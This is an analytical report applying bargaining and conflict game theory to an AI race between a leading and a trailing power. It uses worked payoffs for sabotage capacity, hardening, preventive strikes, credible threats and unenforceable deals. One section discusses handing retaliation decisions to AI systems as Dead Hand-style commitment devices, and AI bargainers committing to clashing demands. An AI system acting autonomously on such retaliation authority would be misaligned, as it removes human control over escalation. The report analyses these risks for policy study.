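The leading power gets whatever its rival does not, so it gains p − ½, or 0.4 points, for each point that hardening takes off s. The same budget rule applies in reverse, so against a rival with s = 0.5, hardening is a better use of effort than racing as long as removing a point of s takes less than 0.8 times the effort of gaining a point of p.

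The two sides are dividing a fixed prize, so the spending changes their shares without adding to the total. Suppose the trailing power can build a capacity with s = 0.3, and the leading power can cut that to 0.05 by hardening. Each programme reduces its owner's payoff by the equivalent of 1 unit out of 100, mostly by delaying the benefits of AI. After these losses, the payoffs from the deal are as follows, with the leading power's first.

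| | Trailing power doesn't build | Trailing power builds |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power doesn't harden | (90, 10) | (78, 21) |
| Leading power hardens | (89, 10) | (87, 11) |

Whatever the leading power does, the trailing power does better by building spoiler capacity, and the leading power then does better by hardening. The split before costs moves from 90:10 to 88:12, and the two sides use up 2 units between them. Each would be 1 unit better off if they agreed to skip both programmes and divide the prize 88:12, but each would need a way to check that the other had skipped its programme. The leading power could also harden first. If its defences held s below 0.025, the capacity would no longer repay its cost, so a rational rival wouldn't build it.

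Hardening may cost the leading power some of its lead, and the trailing power gains from that too. Suppose hardening cuts s from 0.25 to 0.05 but slows the leading power enough to reduce p from 0.9 to 0.85. The trailing power's share falls from 20% to about 17%, so the leading power is right to harden. But that is still almost 7 points more than the trailing power would get with no capacity at all, and 5 of them come from the slower race. A capacity that would almost certainly fail can be worth building if it makes the rival slow down to guard against it. (The leading power can also answer with a threat to punish, as in the earlier example of Nash's threat game.)

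The leader will harden its systems to some extent even if no rival state is building spoiler capacity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that mutual sabotage requires a middle level of security, strong enough to keep AI away from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A leader that protects its models from theft by criminals will lower s as a side effect. The same paper warns that governments are slow and may not develop methods of sabotage in time, so a trailing power that starts late may face stronger defences than it planned for.

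*Against racing to AGI* describes what could follow if hardening makes frontier projects resistant to both cyber attack and covert sabotage. The only deterrent left would be the threat of a missile attack, which the paper calls a dangerously unstable situation. In this report's terms, hardening removes the means of delay first and leaves the means of destruction. The leading power would then face a lower s in the range this analysis has used, but a higher chance that any attack that did come would start a war.

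### What economists know about arming before a bargain

Economists have studied this kind of spending since at least the early 1990s, usually under the name "guns and butter." Their models include a contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' spending on arms into their chances of winning. The overview *Economics of Conflict* compares it to a production function in ordinary economics and stresses that arms matter even without fighting, because they also serve as a bargaining tool and a deterrent. For AI, the equivalent would be a pair of curves showing how much q and s each unit of effort produces, and the budget rule is only as reliable as an analyst's guess at those curves.

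Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their relative position, because they have more reason to put their resources into fighting. A trailing power therefore might not lose to a richer rival that can outspend it. In Hirshleifer's model, each side divides its resources between productive effort and fighting effort. The productive efforts combine into a joint income, and the fighting efforts determine each side's share. Heley (2022) reproduces the model in code in *The Paradox of Power*.

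A simple version, with numbers that are not Hirshleifer's, shows how strong the effect can be. One side has 70 units of resources and the other has 30. Income equals the total effort put into production, and each side's share of it equals its share of the total effort put into fighting. In equilibrium, each side puts 25 units into fighting. That leaves an income of 50, of which the richer side produced 45. They split it equally, so the poorer side has caught up completely, but half of all the resources have gone into fighting.

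Hirshleifer makes an exception for conflicts that are decisive enough, meaning that a small edge in effort brings a large edge in results. In these, the richer side gains relative to the poorer one. In the example, if the income were divided in proportion to the cubes of the fighting efforts, the poorer side would spend all 30 of its units on fighting and the richer side would still get about 64% of what was left. A race for a decisive strategic advantage seems as decisive as a contest can be, which suggests that a poorer state should not count on catching up by racing harder. Sabotage may be less decisive, since an attacker with far fewer resources can sometimes get through. If so, Hirshleifer's paradox gives the weaker side a reason to spoil rather than race, though his model doesn't include that choice.

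*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two sides that arm first and then bargain, which is closer to the AI case than Hirshleifer's model, where contenders take what they can. Each side owns some land securely, and they dispute the rest. Each has a fixed amount of labour, which it can use to make guns or to work the land. The guns determine each side's chance of winning all the disputed land in a fight. Extra land brings diminishing returns, so both sides would rather divide the disputed land than gamble on it, much as two states with log utility would rather divide the future than race for it.

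The authors then compare three rules for dividing the land:

- Under split-the-surplus, both sides gain equally over what they would expect from a fight.
- Under equal sacrifice, both sides give up equal amounts from their ideal outcome, which is the most each could get while the other still preferred a deal to a fight.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls between the two, and gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made.

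If the two sides start out identical, each gets half the disputed land under all three rules, but how much they arm depends on the rule. They make the most guns under split-the-surplus, fewer under Kalai–Smorodinsky and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Guns use up labour, so both sides are best off under equal sacrifice and worst off under split-the-surplus.

The ranking depends on who bears the loss of output from an extra gun. Under split-the-surplus, the gun raises its owner's fallback directly, and the loss shrinks a surplus that both sides share. Under equal sacrifice, the loss lowers the owner's ideal outcome, and the gun helps only indirectly, by lowering the other side's ideal outcome. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against making threats may do some good even when everyone keeps an army, because both sides have less reason to arm under a rule that gives less weight to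 threats.

The proof leaves out Nash's rule, which is harder to handle algebraically. In simulations, Nash's rule behaved most like Kalai–Smorodinsky, so Nash bargainers should arm by a middling amount. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds gains from trade to the model. It finds that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, while at least one of the other rules can support no arming if the gains from trade are large.

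I see two obstacles to applying this to the leading and trailing powers. First, the theorem covers identical sides, and these two are very unequal. In numerical tests, Anbarci and colleagues found that the ranking held when the sides differed moderately, but when they differed greatly, sometimes no single rule was best for both. Second, all three rules give the same division when utility is transferable, so changing the rule could not reduce arming in the linear calculations here. It could help only if the powers' utility from resources is roughly logarithmic.

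A deal may not save money on arms, either. Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, find that two identical sides spend more on arms to guard a negotiated settlement than they would to fight. Fighting in their model also destroys goods, so it may still be worse overall. But the result is a reason not to assume that two powers will disarm once they settle.

### Root's sabotage games

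The RAND paper by Root models the rivalry without a deal. The United States and China first play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Some invented payoffs make the comparison with Nash clearer. Suppose each side gets 50 if both show restraint. If only one sabotages, it gets 60 and the other gets 20. If both sabotage, each gets 30. Each side does better by sabotaging whether it expects restraint (60 rather than 50) or sabotage (30 rather than 20), so both sabotage and end up with 30.

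Now suppose the same two sides can make binding agreements, as in Nash's bargaining model. Sabotage, the equilibrium action in the game without such agreements, becomes each side's optimal threat. These threats set the disagreement point at (30, 30). By agreeing not to carry them out, the two sides save 40 units and split them equally, so each gets 50. Each side's gain of 20 depends on the two governments being able to make a binding agreement.

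The two models also differ on whether sabotage helps the side that carries it out. In a prisoner's dilemma, sabotage leaves a side better off than holding back, whether or not the rival sabotages too. In the earlier example with no-deal payoffs of 90 and 10, sabotage halved the trailing power's payoff. Root's assumption that sabotage helps the saboteur fits sabotage that delays the leader and lets the follower catch up. If the race restarts at 70:30 odds, for example, the trailing power's expected payoff rises from 10 to 30. The assumption fits poorly when sabotage destroys the prize. An analyst should decide which kind of sabotage the trailing power could carry out before using either result.

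Root then adds three complications to the basic game. AGI breakthroughs may produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance, the two sides may play repeatedly, and either may strike first. He finds that each makes competition and instability worse. This is surprising for repetition, since players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can often sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who breaks it. A likely reason is that a breakthrough might end the game, leaving nobody to punish the defector. In Root's last version, risks that build up for both sides, such as misuse, misalignment or the spread of dangerous AI to others, could create conditions for the two powers to cooperate on nonproliferation.

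*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the analogy for the race itself. The disagreement matters here because the case for sabotage as a dominant strategy depends entirely on how each government ranks the four outcomes. If each prefers restraint as long as its rival also shows it, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium too, and their main problem is reassuring each other.

### Showing the capacity or hiding it

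Spoiler capacity improves the trailing power's terms only if the leading power knows about it, but a leader that knows might attack first. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. A leading power that struck the trailing power's spoiler capacity would be acting to secure those advantages.

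Tan gives a condition for a nuclear first strike that can be adapted to this decision. A strike is worth making if

π × V > I + (1 − π) × D

where π is the chance that it disarms the rival, V is the gain from disarming it, I is the cost of striking, and D is the damage if the rival hits back. For a strike on spoiler capacity, V is the share the leading power would otherwise concede, or 0.4 × s. With a prize of 100, a cost of 1 and damage of 50 (all invented), the leading power needs the following confidence in its strike.

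| Spoiler capacity (s) | Gain from removing it | Confidence needed to strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 73% |

A larger capacity gives the leading power more reason to attack it. The trailing power can reduce that risk by making the capacity hard to find or destroy, which lowers π, or by being able to retaliate by other means, which raises D. At s = 0.25, doubling D to 100 raises the confidence the leading power needs that a strike would succeed from 85% to 92%. The risk of attack is probably highest while the capacity is visible but unfinished, because the leading power can then destroy it before it can be used.

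Tan uses the formula to contrast nuclear deterrence with the AGI race. In a nuclear standoff, the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage retaliation would do. In Tan's race, the winner dominates so completely that the loser has no second strike, and fear of retaliation deters nobody. Spoiler capacity that survived an attack would give the loser something like a second strike, but only until the winner's dominance was complete.

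Hiding the capacity avoids provoking a strike, but the leading power's offer then stays at 10%. If s is really 0.25, the trailing power expects only 7.5% from refusing and carrying out the sabotage, so it will take the 10% and will have wasted whatever it spent on the capacity. A hidden capacity can be useful in a war, but it can't improve the offer until someone reveals it.

Announcing the capacity may not work either. Any state would like its rival to believe that s is high, so a leading power should discount claims made without evidence. A demonstration would be more convincing, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists among its open questions whether repeated sabotage is viable. The trailing power can demonstrate a method without losing it only if the method still works against a defender who knows about it.

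Suppose that a strike would leave the trailing power with 5% of the prize, and that hiding the capacity leaves it with 10%. If it reveals a capacity with s = 0.25 and the leading power neither strikes nor reduces s, it gets 20%, so revealing is worthwhile as long as the chance of provoking a strike is below two-thirds. If the leading power uses what it learns to cut s to 0.1, the deal gives the trailing power only 14%, and the highest acceptable chance of a strike falls to 44%. Both limits count only the lost share of the prize, so a government that also counted the lives at risk in a war would accept a far lower chance of a strike.

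### Investing in resilience

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to ride out the arrival of AGI, whoever gets there first. Their AGI Rideout strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, calls for making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They present it as a plan neither to win the race nor to slow it down. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also argues that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy.

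Resilience is a form of hardening for a leading power. A leader that can absorb an attack also has much less reason to launch one, which the share formula leaves out. Cutting s from 0.25 to 0.05 improves the leader's terms by 8 points. It also reduces the gain from a first strike from 10 units to 2, which in the example above raises the confidence the leader needs before striking from 85% to 98%. But the trailing power loses bargaining strength, and if it concludes that only missiles would still work, the danger that *Against racing to AGI* describes returns.

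A trailing power could adopt the second part of the strategy for itself. Suppose it invests in forces, supplies and institutions that would let the loser of the race keep a fraction f of the prize. With no spoiler capacity on either side, its share becomes

Trailing power's share = q + f × (1 − 2q)

At q = 0.1, each point of f adds 0.8 points to the trailing power's share, twice what a point of s adds. If the loser could keep a tenth of the prize, the trailing power would get 18%, almost as much as it would get from a 25% chance of successful sabotage. It would get this without threatening anyone, and the leading power would have no spoiler capacity to strike. It is unclear whether any state could protect a tenth of the future against a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. If none could, a point of f may cost far more than two points of s, which would leave spoiling as the cheaper investment.

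## Testing whether the threat would be carried out

A trailing power may have a capacity that survives hardening and still not want to use it. Nash's model avoids this problem because its threats are binding. Suppose instead that both sides can choose again once the talks fail. The AI figures below are new calculations from Forethought's numbers (10,000 units for the winner, 1 for the loser and 10 for each side now), with log utility unless noted.

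### Choosing again after the talks fail

Game theorists test threats using subgame perfection. A subgame is the rest of a game from a point where the players know what has happened so far. Strategies are subgame perfect if they form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that nobody expects to reach. Analysts check this by working backwards from the last decision. If carrying out a threat would hurt the side that made it when the time came, the other side ignores it.

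Here the subgame that matters begins when the talks fail. The trailing power can let the race run, which is worth 4(1 − p) to it, or attempt denial, which would keep both sides at 10 units and is worth 1 if it works. It prefers to attempt denial if

1 > 4(1 − p), or p > 0.75

The value of s doesn't affect this threshold as long as a failed attempt returns the trailing power to the race without penalty. At p = 0.9, the race is worth 0.4 to the trailing power, so successful denial would raise its utility by 0.6. It would therefore attempt denial even without a prior commitment, and a leading power that knew its preferences would expect it to.

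With linear utility, the race is worth about 1,000 units to the trailing power at p = 0.9, and denial would leave it with 10. It would carry out denial only if its own chance of winning were below about 0.1%. It would not carry out destruction under either kind of utility, because destruction would leave it with 0.1 units and even certain defeat would leave it with 1.

*Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game* (Houba and Bolt, 1997) analyses a version of Nash's game in which the parties can't commit themselves, and its results also differ from the standard ones. Houba and Bolt can recover the standard results by adding assumptions, which they take as a sign that the standard analysis makes those assumptions implicitly.

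### What makes denial believable

The 0.75 threshold depends on the loser ending up worse off than it is today. If the loser could keep its present 10 units, perhaps because its nuclear forces protected them, losing the race would be no worse for it than successful denial, and it would still have some chance of winning. It would then never carry out denial, whatever the value of p. At p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, its share would drop from about 35% to about 12%. The leading power therefore has a cheap way to weaken the threat: it can guarantee the loser its present holdings, which are a thousandth of the prize. (The trailing power would have to believe that a victorious rival would keep this promise.)

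Retaliation also raises the threshold. Suppose it would lower the trailing power's utility by 0.5, as much as a drop from 10 units to about 3. The table shows how high p must be for an attempt at denial to be worthwhile.

| When the leading power retaliates | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Above 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
| Only after a successful attack | Above 0.875 | Above 0.875 |
| Only after a failed attack | Above 0.875 | Never worthwhile |
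| After any attack | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

In the last row, the attack always lowers the trailing power's utility by 0.5 but succeeds at most half the time. Success can't add more than 1, so the expected gain never exceeds the loss. At p = 0.9, the expected gain is 0.3 for an attack with s = 0.5 and only 0.15 for one with s = 0.25. Retaliation can easily make an otherwise believable threat unbelievable.

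But the leading power's threat to retaliate has to pass the same test. After successful denial, retaliating would not restore its lead, so it would gain nothing directly. After a failed attack, it still has a lead to protect and may want to prevent a second attempt. Retaliation is therefore more believable after failure, and at s = 0.25 the threat of retaliation after failure is enough to deter the attack. Governments might also retaliate out of anger or to impress other states, but the model includes neither motive.

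A threat that isn't believable today may become believable later. At p = 0.7, the race is worth 1.2 to the trailing power, so it wouldn't attempt denial. Suppose that news will soon move p to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances, and that the trailing power can wait for the news before deciding. It would attack if p rose to 0.9 and keep racing if p fell to 0.5. With s = 0.5, having this option raises its share of a deal made today from about 31% to about 42%. The benefit disappears if an attack after the news would come too late to work.

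### How much of the share remains

The next table gives the trailing power's share at p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, first if it is bound to carry out its threat and then if it is free to choose whether to do so. The table leaves out retaliation. Delay means the race restarts with 70:30 odds.

| Threat | Log utility, bound | Log utility, free to choose | Linear utility, bound | Linear utility, free to choose |
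|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 39% | 11.5% | 30% | 10% |
| Denial | 35% | 35% | 30% | 10% |
| Delay | 21.5% | 21.5% | 20% | 20% |

With log utility, committing to destruction gives a state only about 4 percentage points more than a believable threat of denial would. Without any believable threat, its share falls back to 11.5%. Commitment is therefore worth most to a state that could destroy the prize but has no good way to deny it.

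With linear utility, the mildest threat, delaying the rival, works best if the trailing power can't commit in advance to carrying out a threat. The trailing power would be willing to cause a delay because restarting the race would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 30%, whereas destroying the prize would give up its remaining 10% chance.

A threat of denial is hard to believe under the preferences that would make it most useful to the trailing power. If the leading power had log utility and the trailing power had linear utility, a binding threat would raise the trailing power's share from 38% to 74%, the most extreme result of the earlier share calculation. But a state with linear utility wouldn't carry out denial at p = 0.9, so its share would stay at 38%. If the utilities were reversed, the threat would be believable but would raise the trailing power's share only to 9%.

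The leading power can't observe its rival's utility. A state with linear utility has some reason to pretend that it dreads losing everything, and a leader that suspects this may discount the threat. If the leader thinks there is only an even chance that its rival would act, s = 0.5 has roughly the effect of s = 0.25.

### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discusses "the threat that leaves something to chance", a way to use threats that nobody would deliberately carry out. A state can take a step that might lead to war through accident, misjudgement or loss of control, and leave its rival to end the danger by giving way. *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, describes his general approach, which treats even war as a bargaining problem and excludes cases where the parties' interests are wholly opposed or wholly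 shared.

An attempt at denial could carry this kind of risk. Suppose a successful attack might escalate into destruction, which has a utility of −1 for each side. At p = 0.9, the trailing power would still go ahead if the chance of escalation were below 30%, because its expected utility would exceed the 0.4 it expects from the race. With s = 0.5 and a chance of escalation just under 30%, the threat would still be believable, but the trailing power would get about 36% in a deal, only slightly more than the 35% it would get if denial carried no such risk.

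Schelling's idea matters more if the trailing power has no means of denial. Suppose the leading power offers 11.5%, the trailing power holds out for 35%, and a crisis begins that could end in destruction. We can calculate the highest risk of destruction each side would accept to get its own terms instead of the other's.

- The leading power would go from a utility of 3.81 to 3.95 if its rival gave way. Since destruction would leave it at −1, it should accept a risk of no more than about 3%.
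- The trailing power would go from 3.06 to 3.54, and it should accept a risk of up to about 11%.

The trailing power can therefore bid higher in the kind of nuclear auction Fearon describes. If destruction had a utility of −6, the limits would fall to about 1% and 5%, but the trailing power would still tolerate about four times as much risk. It would also tolerate more risk if utility were linear, because a dispute over 10% or 30% matters more to the side with less.

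For this to work, the danger has to be real and partly outside both governments' control. If the trailing power could stop the crisis at any moment, its rival could wait for it to do so. The leading power must also have time to concede and be able to end the danger by conceding. A military crisis that lasts for weeks may meet these conditions, but a secret attack that succeeds or fails within an hour does not, because it leaves the leading power no chance to give way. A government that would accept an 11% risk of destruction for a better share of the future is reckless by most people's standards, even if taking that risk increases its expected utility.

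### A reputation for stubbornness

Abreu and Pearce derive Nash's result from a different kind of doubt. In their 2007 model, two sides bargain over many periods. In each period they make demands and take actions, whose consequences they bear while they wait for a deal. Either side can end the bargaining by accepting the other's offer, which becomes an enforceable contract. If both sides are known to be rational, the model has so many equilibria that almost any efficient division is possible.

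Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that either side is stubborn, meaning that it follows a fixed plan whatever the consequences. A rational bargainer can imitate the stubborn type that insists on its share under Nash's theory and carries out Nash's threat while it waits. The rational bargainer now has a reason to carry out the threat, because stopping would reveal that it isn't stubborn.

In the earlier example of Nash's threat game, the deal was 75:25, with payoffs of 40 and −10 if both threats were carried out. Suppose the trailing power demands 25 and sabotages while it waits, and the leading power demands 85 and punishes. Each side has to decide how long to hold out.

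- By waiting, the leading power gets 40 instead of the 75 on offer, in the hope of getting 85. It gives up 35 for as long as it waits, in order to gain 10.
- The trailing power gets −10 instead of 15, in the hope of getting 25. It gives up 25 in order to gain 10.

In equilibrium, each side concedes at random, at a rate that makes the other just willing to keep waiting. Since waiting costs the leading power more, the trailing power has to concede at a higher rate to keep it waiting. With an interest rate of 10% a year, the concession rates are 35% a year for the trailing power and 25% for the leading power. The faster a side is expected to concede, the more stubborn it looks each day that it doesn't. The trailing power's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows faster, and the leading power can match it only by often conceding at the very start.

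If each side's stance has a 1% chance of being genuine, the leading power concedes immediately with a probability of about 73%. This rises to about 98% if the chance is one in a million. The trailing power can thus expect almost all of the 25 that Nash's theory gives it. If it had demanded 35 against a rival that demanded 75, the rates would have been reversed and the trailing power would have been the one to concede. Abreu and Pearce also show that complicated plans, such as demands that change over time, bring essentially no advantage over this fixed plan.

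Without the sabotage, the leading power would get 88 while it waited, more than the 75 it would get by conceding, so it would have no reason to settle.

Abreu and Pearce's *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015) returns to the two-stage game. They formalise a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to choose among the game's equilibria, and apply similar reasoning to repeated games with contracts. They write that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in the repeated setting than in Nash's original one.

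The repeated model suits sabotage that a trailing power can sustain, such as disrupting its rival's projects every month until it gets a deal. It suits destroying the prize much less well, because a state can do that only once, so reputation does little to make the threat credible. The race may also end before the bargaining does. In the example, the sides concede at rates that imply waits of years, and a trailing power that is six months behind may not have that much time.

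### When stubbornness is hard to recognise

In the 2007 model, truly stubborn bargainers announce their plans at the start and never pretend to follow different ones. A side that faces an apparently stubborn opponent therefore knows that the opponent either will never give in or is a rational bargainer pretending to be stubborn. *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops this assumption and adds "soft" types, which look just as tough at first but may concede later.

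Wolitzky's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the two sides can share a total payoff of 2. If the only stubborn type insists on a payoff of 1 and defects until it gets it, two rational bargainers get 1 each in every equilibrium, however rare that type is. If nine out of ten stubborn bargainers are soft, almost any division becomes possible, from about 5:95 to 95:5.

The reason is that looking tough no longer persuades anyone quickly. The opponent demands everything and waits, because soft types concede often enough to make waiting worthwhile. It gives up only once every soft type would have conceded. With an interest rate of 5% a year, that takes 46 years. At 50% it takes less than five, but either way a payoff at the end is worth only a tenth of what it would be worth today, so hardly any rational bargainer would want to imitate the tough type.

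Wolitzky points out that a small number of soft types would not overturn Abreu and Pearce's result. Which paper's conclusion applies therefore depends on how likely a state that vows to keep up its sabotage until it gets its share is to soften later rather than hold out for good. Governments change leaders and reconsider expensive policies, so softening seems the more natural guess. If so, reputation alone is a weak reason to expect Nash's division, and no reason to expect any other particular division. A state could do better by making its stance harder to abandon over time. Wolitzky suggests that types which get tougher may be more worth imitating, because they penalise an opponent for waiting.

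### AI systems as commitment devices

A state might try to solve the problem by handing the decision to a machine. Forethought suggests that each side could give authority to AI systems programmed to retaliate even when retaliation no longer made sense. It compares them with "Dead Hand", a Soviet system designed to allow a nuclear response even if the country's leaders were dead. An AI system could be much less crude, answering a small violation with a small response.

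In the bargaining model, a device like this would move a state from the "free to choose" columns of the table to the "bound" columns. A state with log utility that can already make a believable threat of denial would gain little. Its share would rise from 35% to 39%, and it would lose more than it had gained if the device triggered destruction by mistake. The extra share would not be worth a chance of error above about 1%. A state with no believable threat would go from 11.5% to 39%, and by the same reasoning should tolerate a chance of error of up to almost 12%. The states most tempted to build such devices are therefore those with the fewest alternatives, and they may also be less able to build them safely.

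The rival must be able to tell what the device would do. Forethought warns that one state may find it hard to verify what the other's AI system is programmed to do. Letting inspectors examine the system might help, but it could also reveal how to disable it.

Both sides can use the technology. If the leading power could bind itself to retaliate after every attack, the last row of the retaliation table would apply and the trailing power would no longer choose to attempt denial. The trailing power might respond by binding itself to attack anyway. If the talks then failed, each side would be bound to do something it would never choose at that point.

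### Committing to incompatible demands

A state that can bind itself to a threat can probably also bind itself to a demand. In Nash's model the sides commit only to threats and then bargain, but a side that could fix its demand first would try to take nearly the whole surplus. In the linear example with p = 0.9 and s = 0.5, binding threats lead to a 70:30 deal, and if bargaining fails, the leading power gets 45 and the trailing power gets 5. Suppose the leading power can commit to demanding 90 and the trailing power to demanding 50, and each must decide without seeing the other's choice. If only one side commits, the other accepts what is left.

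| | Trailing power stays flexible | Trailing power commits |
|---|---|---|
| Leading power stays flexible | (70, 30) | (50, 50) |
| Leading power commits | (90, 10) | (45, 5) |

Each side wants to commit if the other stays flexible, and to stay flexible if the other commits. This game has two equilibria in which exactly one side commits. In a third equilibrium, each side commits with 80% probability, and their demands clash 64% of the time. The leading power then gets 54 on average and the trailing power gets 14, so together they lose almost a third of the prize. The trailing power is barely better off than it would be without spoiler capacity.

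*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats this as a general danger for powerful AI systems. Credible commitments could help them cooperate, for instance by letting each one promise to cooperate only if the other has made the same promise. But the same commitments could also let several parties lock in demands that can't all be met.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how such a clash could happen. Before bargaining, each AI system can commit to some limits on how it will bargain, find out what the other has committed to, or prepare better strategies. Bargaining starts once each knows which procedure, or "program", the other has adopted. A program can depend on the other side's program, so a system needn't give in to whoever commits first. A system might demand everything if it can prove its opponent would eventually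 accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if refused.

A system might even choose not to learn about its rival's commitments, because the rival has less reason to commit to a high demand if nobody will see it in time to respond. But if both sides reason this way, they could lock in incompatible demands without knowing it. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so the danger doesn't come from bluffing or poor verification. The model also doesn't assume that the two sides reach an equilibrium, so the chance of a clash could differ from the 64% in the example, and two overconfident systems could clash every time.

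More careful commitments could limit the damage from a clash. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* constructs strategies that, if all parties adopt them, guarantee each party at least as much as it would get from the trade it likes least. If the possible trades in the example ran from 90:10 to 50:50, a clash would leave the leading power with at least 50 and the trailing power with at least 10, instead of 45 and 5. But if a clash gave each side only that minimum, neither would lose anything by insisting on its high demand, because giving way would bring it no more. Unless the strategies also discouraged high demands, the two powers could end up with less on average than in the equilibrium where they clash 64% of the time.

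## Testing whether the agreed share would last

In Nash's model, neither side can go back on a deal. Between two governments, a deal lasts only while each would rather keep it than break it, unless something enforces it. This is a serious problem for a trailing power, which would agree to its share now but collect most of it later, when the leading power might be much stronger. The AI figures below are new calculations and use linear utility unless noted.

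### If the leader reopens the deal

Suppose the two powers agree on a 70:30 split when p is 0.9 and s is 0.5. A few years later, the leading power has pulled further ahead and hardened its systems, raising p to 0.99 and reducing s to 0.05. If it insists on new terms, the share formula gives the trailing power only about 3.5%. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Situation | p | s | Trailing power's share |
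|---|---|---|---|
| Original deal | 0.9 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Only the leading power's odds improve | 0.99 | 0.5 | 25.5% |
| Only the spoiler capacity declines | 0.9 | 0.05 | 12% |
| Both change | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.5% |

The agreed share shrinks mainly because the trailing power loses its spoiler capacity. If it kept that capacity, it would still get 25.5% from a rival that was almost certain to win. Spoiler capacity therefore secures a lasting share only if the capacity itself lasts or something else enforces the deal.

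The leading power might not pull ahead. If 0.9 is the right estimate today, it has about a 91% chance of reaching 0.99. Suppose that in the other 9% of cases the trailing power wins and is the one to break the deal. An unenforceable deal is then worth about 12% to the trailing power on average, barely more than the 10% it would expect with no spoiler capacity.

If sabotage would destroy the prize, the trailing power would do worse by attacking now, while s is still 0.5, because attacking would leave it with an expected 5%. But if sabotage would restart the race at 70:30 odds, attacking now is worth 20% to the trailing power, while the unenforceable deal is worth only about 11%. Both powers would prefer some lasting deal to an attack that did any damage, but the trailing power would attack anyway because it couldn't rely on its rival to keep that deal.

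### Fearon and Powell on broken promises

War is a puzzle for theories of rational bargaining because fighting is destructive, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two reasons why rational states might not reach one. They may have private information and reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to uphold a deal. He also considers issues that the two sides cannot divide, but Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argues that these are a problem of trust too.

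Fearon illustrates the trust problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to leave him alone. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead man can't retaliate. States are in this position if the advantage of striking first is greater than the two sides' combined costs of war. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently believed strongly in striking first, they didn't reason this way.

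He considers preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later, more common. Powell gives a general condition for it. Two sides divide a stream of benefits, and either can fight at any time to lock in an expected share, although fighting destroys some of the benefits. Suppose side 1 is about to become stronger. To keep the peace, it can offer side 2 everything available now, plus whatever side 1 could not win by fighting later. Any more generous promise would be worthless, because side 1 would break it once it was stronger. Side 2 therefore fights if

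δ × M1(next) − M1(now) > B − [M1(now) + M2(now)]

where B is the total value of the stream, M1 and M2 are what each side can lock in by fighting, and δ is the weight the sides give to the next period compared with this one. The left side of the inequality measures the shift in power. The right side is the surplus from not fighting. War breaks out if the shift is larger than the surplus, even though both sides have complete information.

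In the simplest case, one side's chance of winning a war rises once and then stays the same. If a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits and both sides are very patient, the declining side attacks if it expects its rival's chance to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy only a twentieth, a rise of just over 5 points is enough. Limited sabotage that destroys little is therefore a more tempting preventive measure than a destructive war.

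The AI case may be worse than Powell's. His rising side can at least hand over everything that exists now. In Forethought's numbers, each power holds only 10 units today. The leading power would have to pay the trailing power in the example above almost 900 units in advance to make it indifferent between the unenforceable deal and an attack. The leading power can't do this because almost all the wealth it promises to share doesn't exist yet.

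A gradual shift in power is less dangerous than a sudden one. Powell restates a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that also provides military strength, so each concession lets the side that gains it demand more. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and never fights. But if the next concession, such as a mountain pass, would sharply increase its rival's power, it fights. By the same reasoning, a trailing power might keep conceding on chips or market access as its position slowly worsened, then attack when it expected its rival to make a breakthrough.

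### Keeping the balance and building an enforcer

Forethought considers several ways to hold two great powers to a resource-sharing deal. In one, both sides grow in step to keep the agreed balance and retaliate against small violations. This works only if each side can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet. In the 70:30 deal, the leading power gets 70% if it complies. It could get about 96.5% if it secretly became almost invulnerable, but only an expected 45% if its rival noticed in time and carried out the sabotage. It should therefore break the deal if it thinks its chance of escaping detection is above about 49%. Forethought warns that a state might be able to amass the decisive technologies in secret.

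A more direct remedy would follow the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on hardening. If the leading power agreed to leave s at 0.5, its rival's share would still be 25.5% when p reached 0.99. But the leading power would also leave its most valuable systems exposed to criminals. It could start hardening them in secret, so the limit would itself need enforcement.

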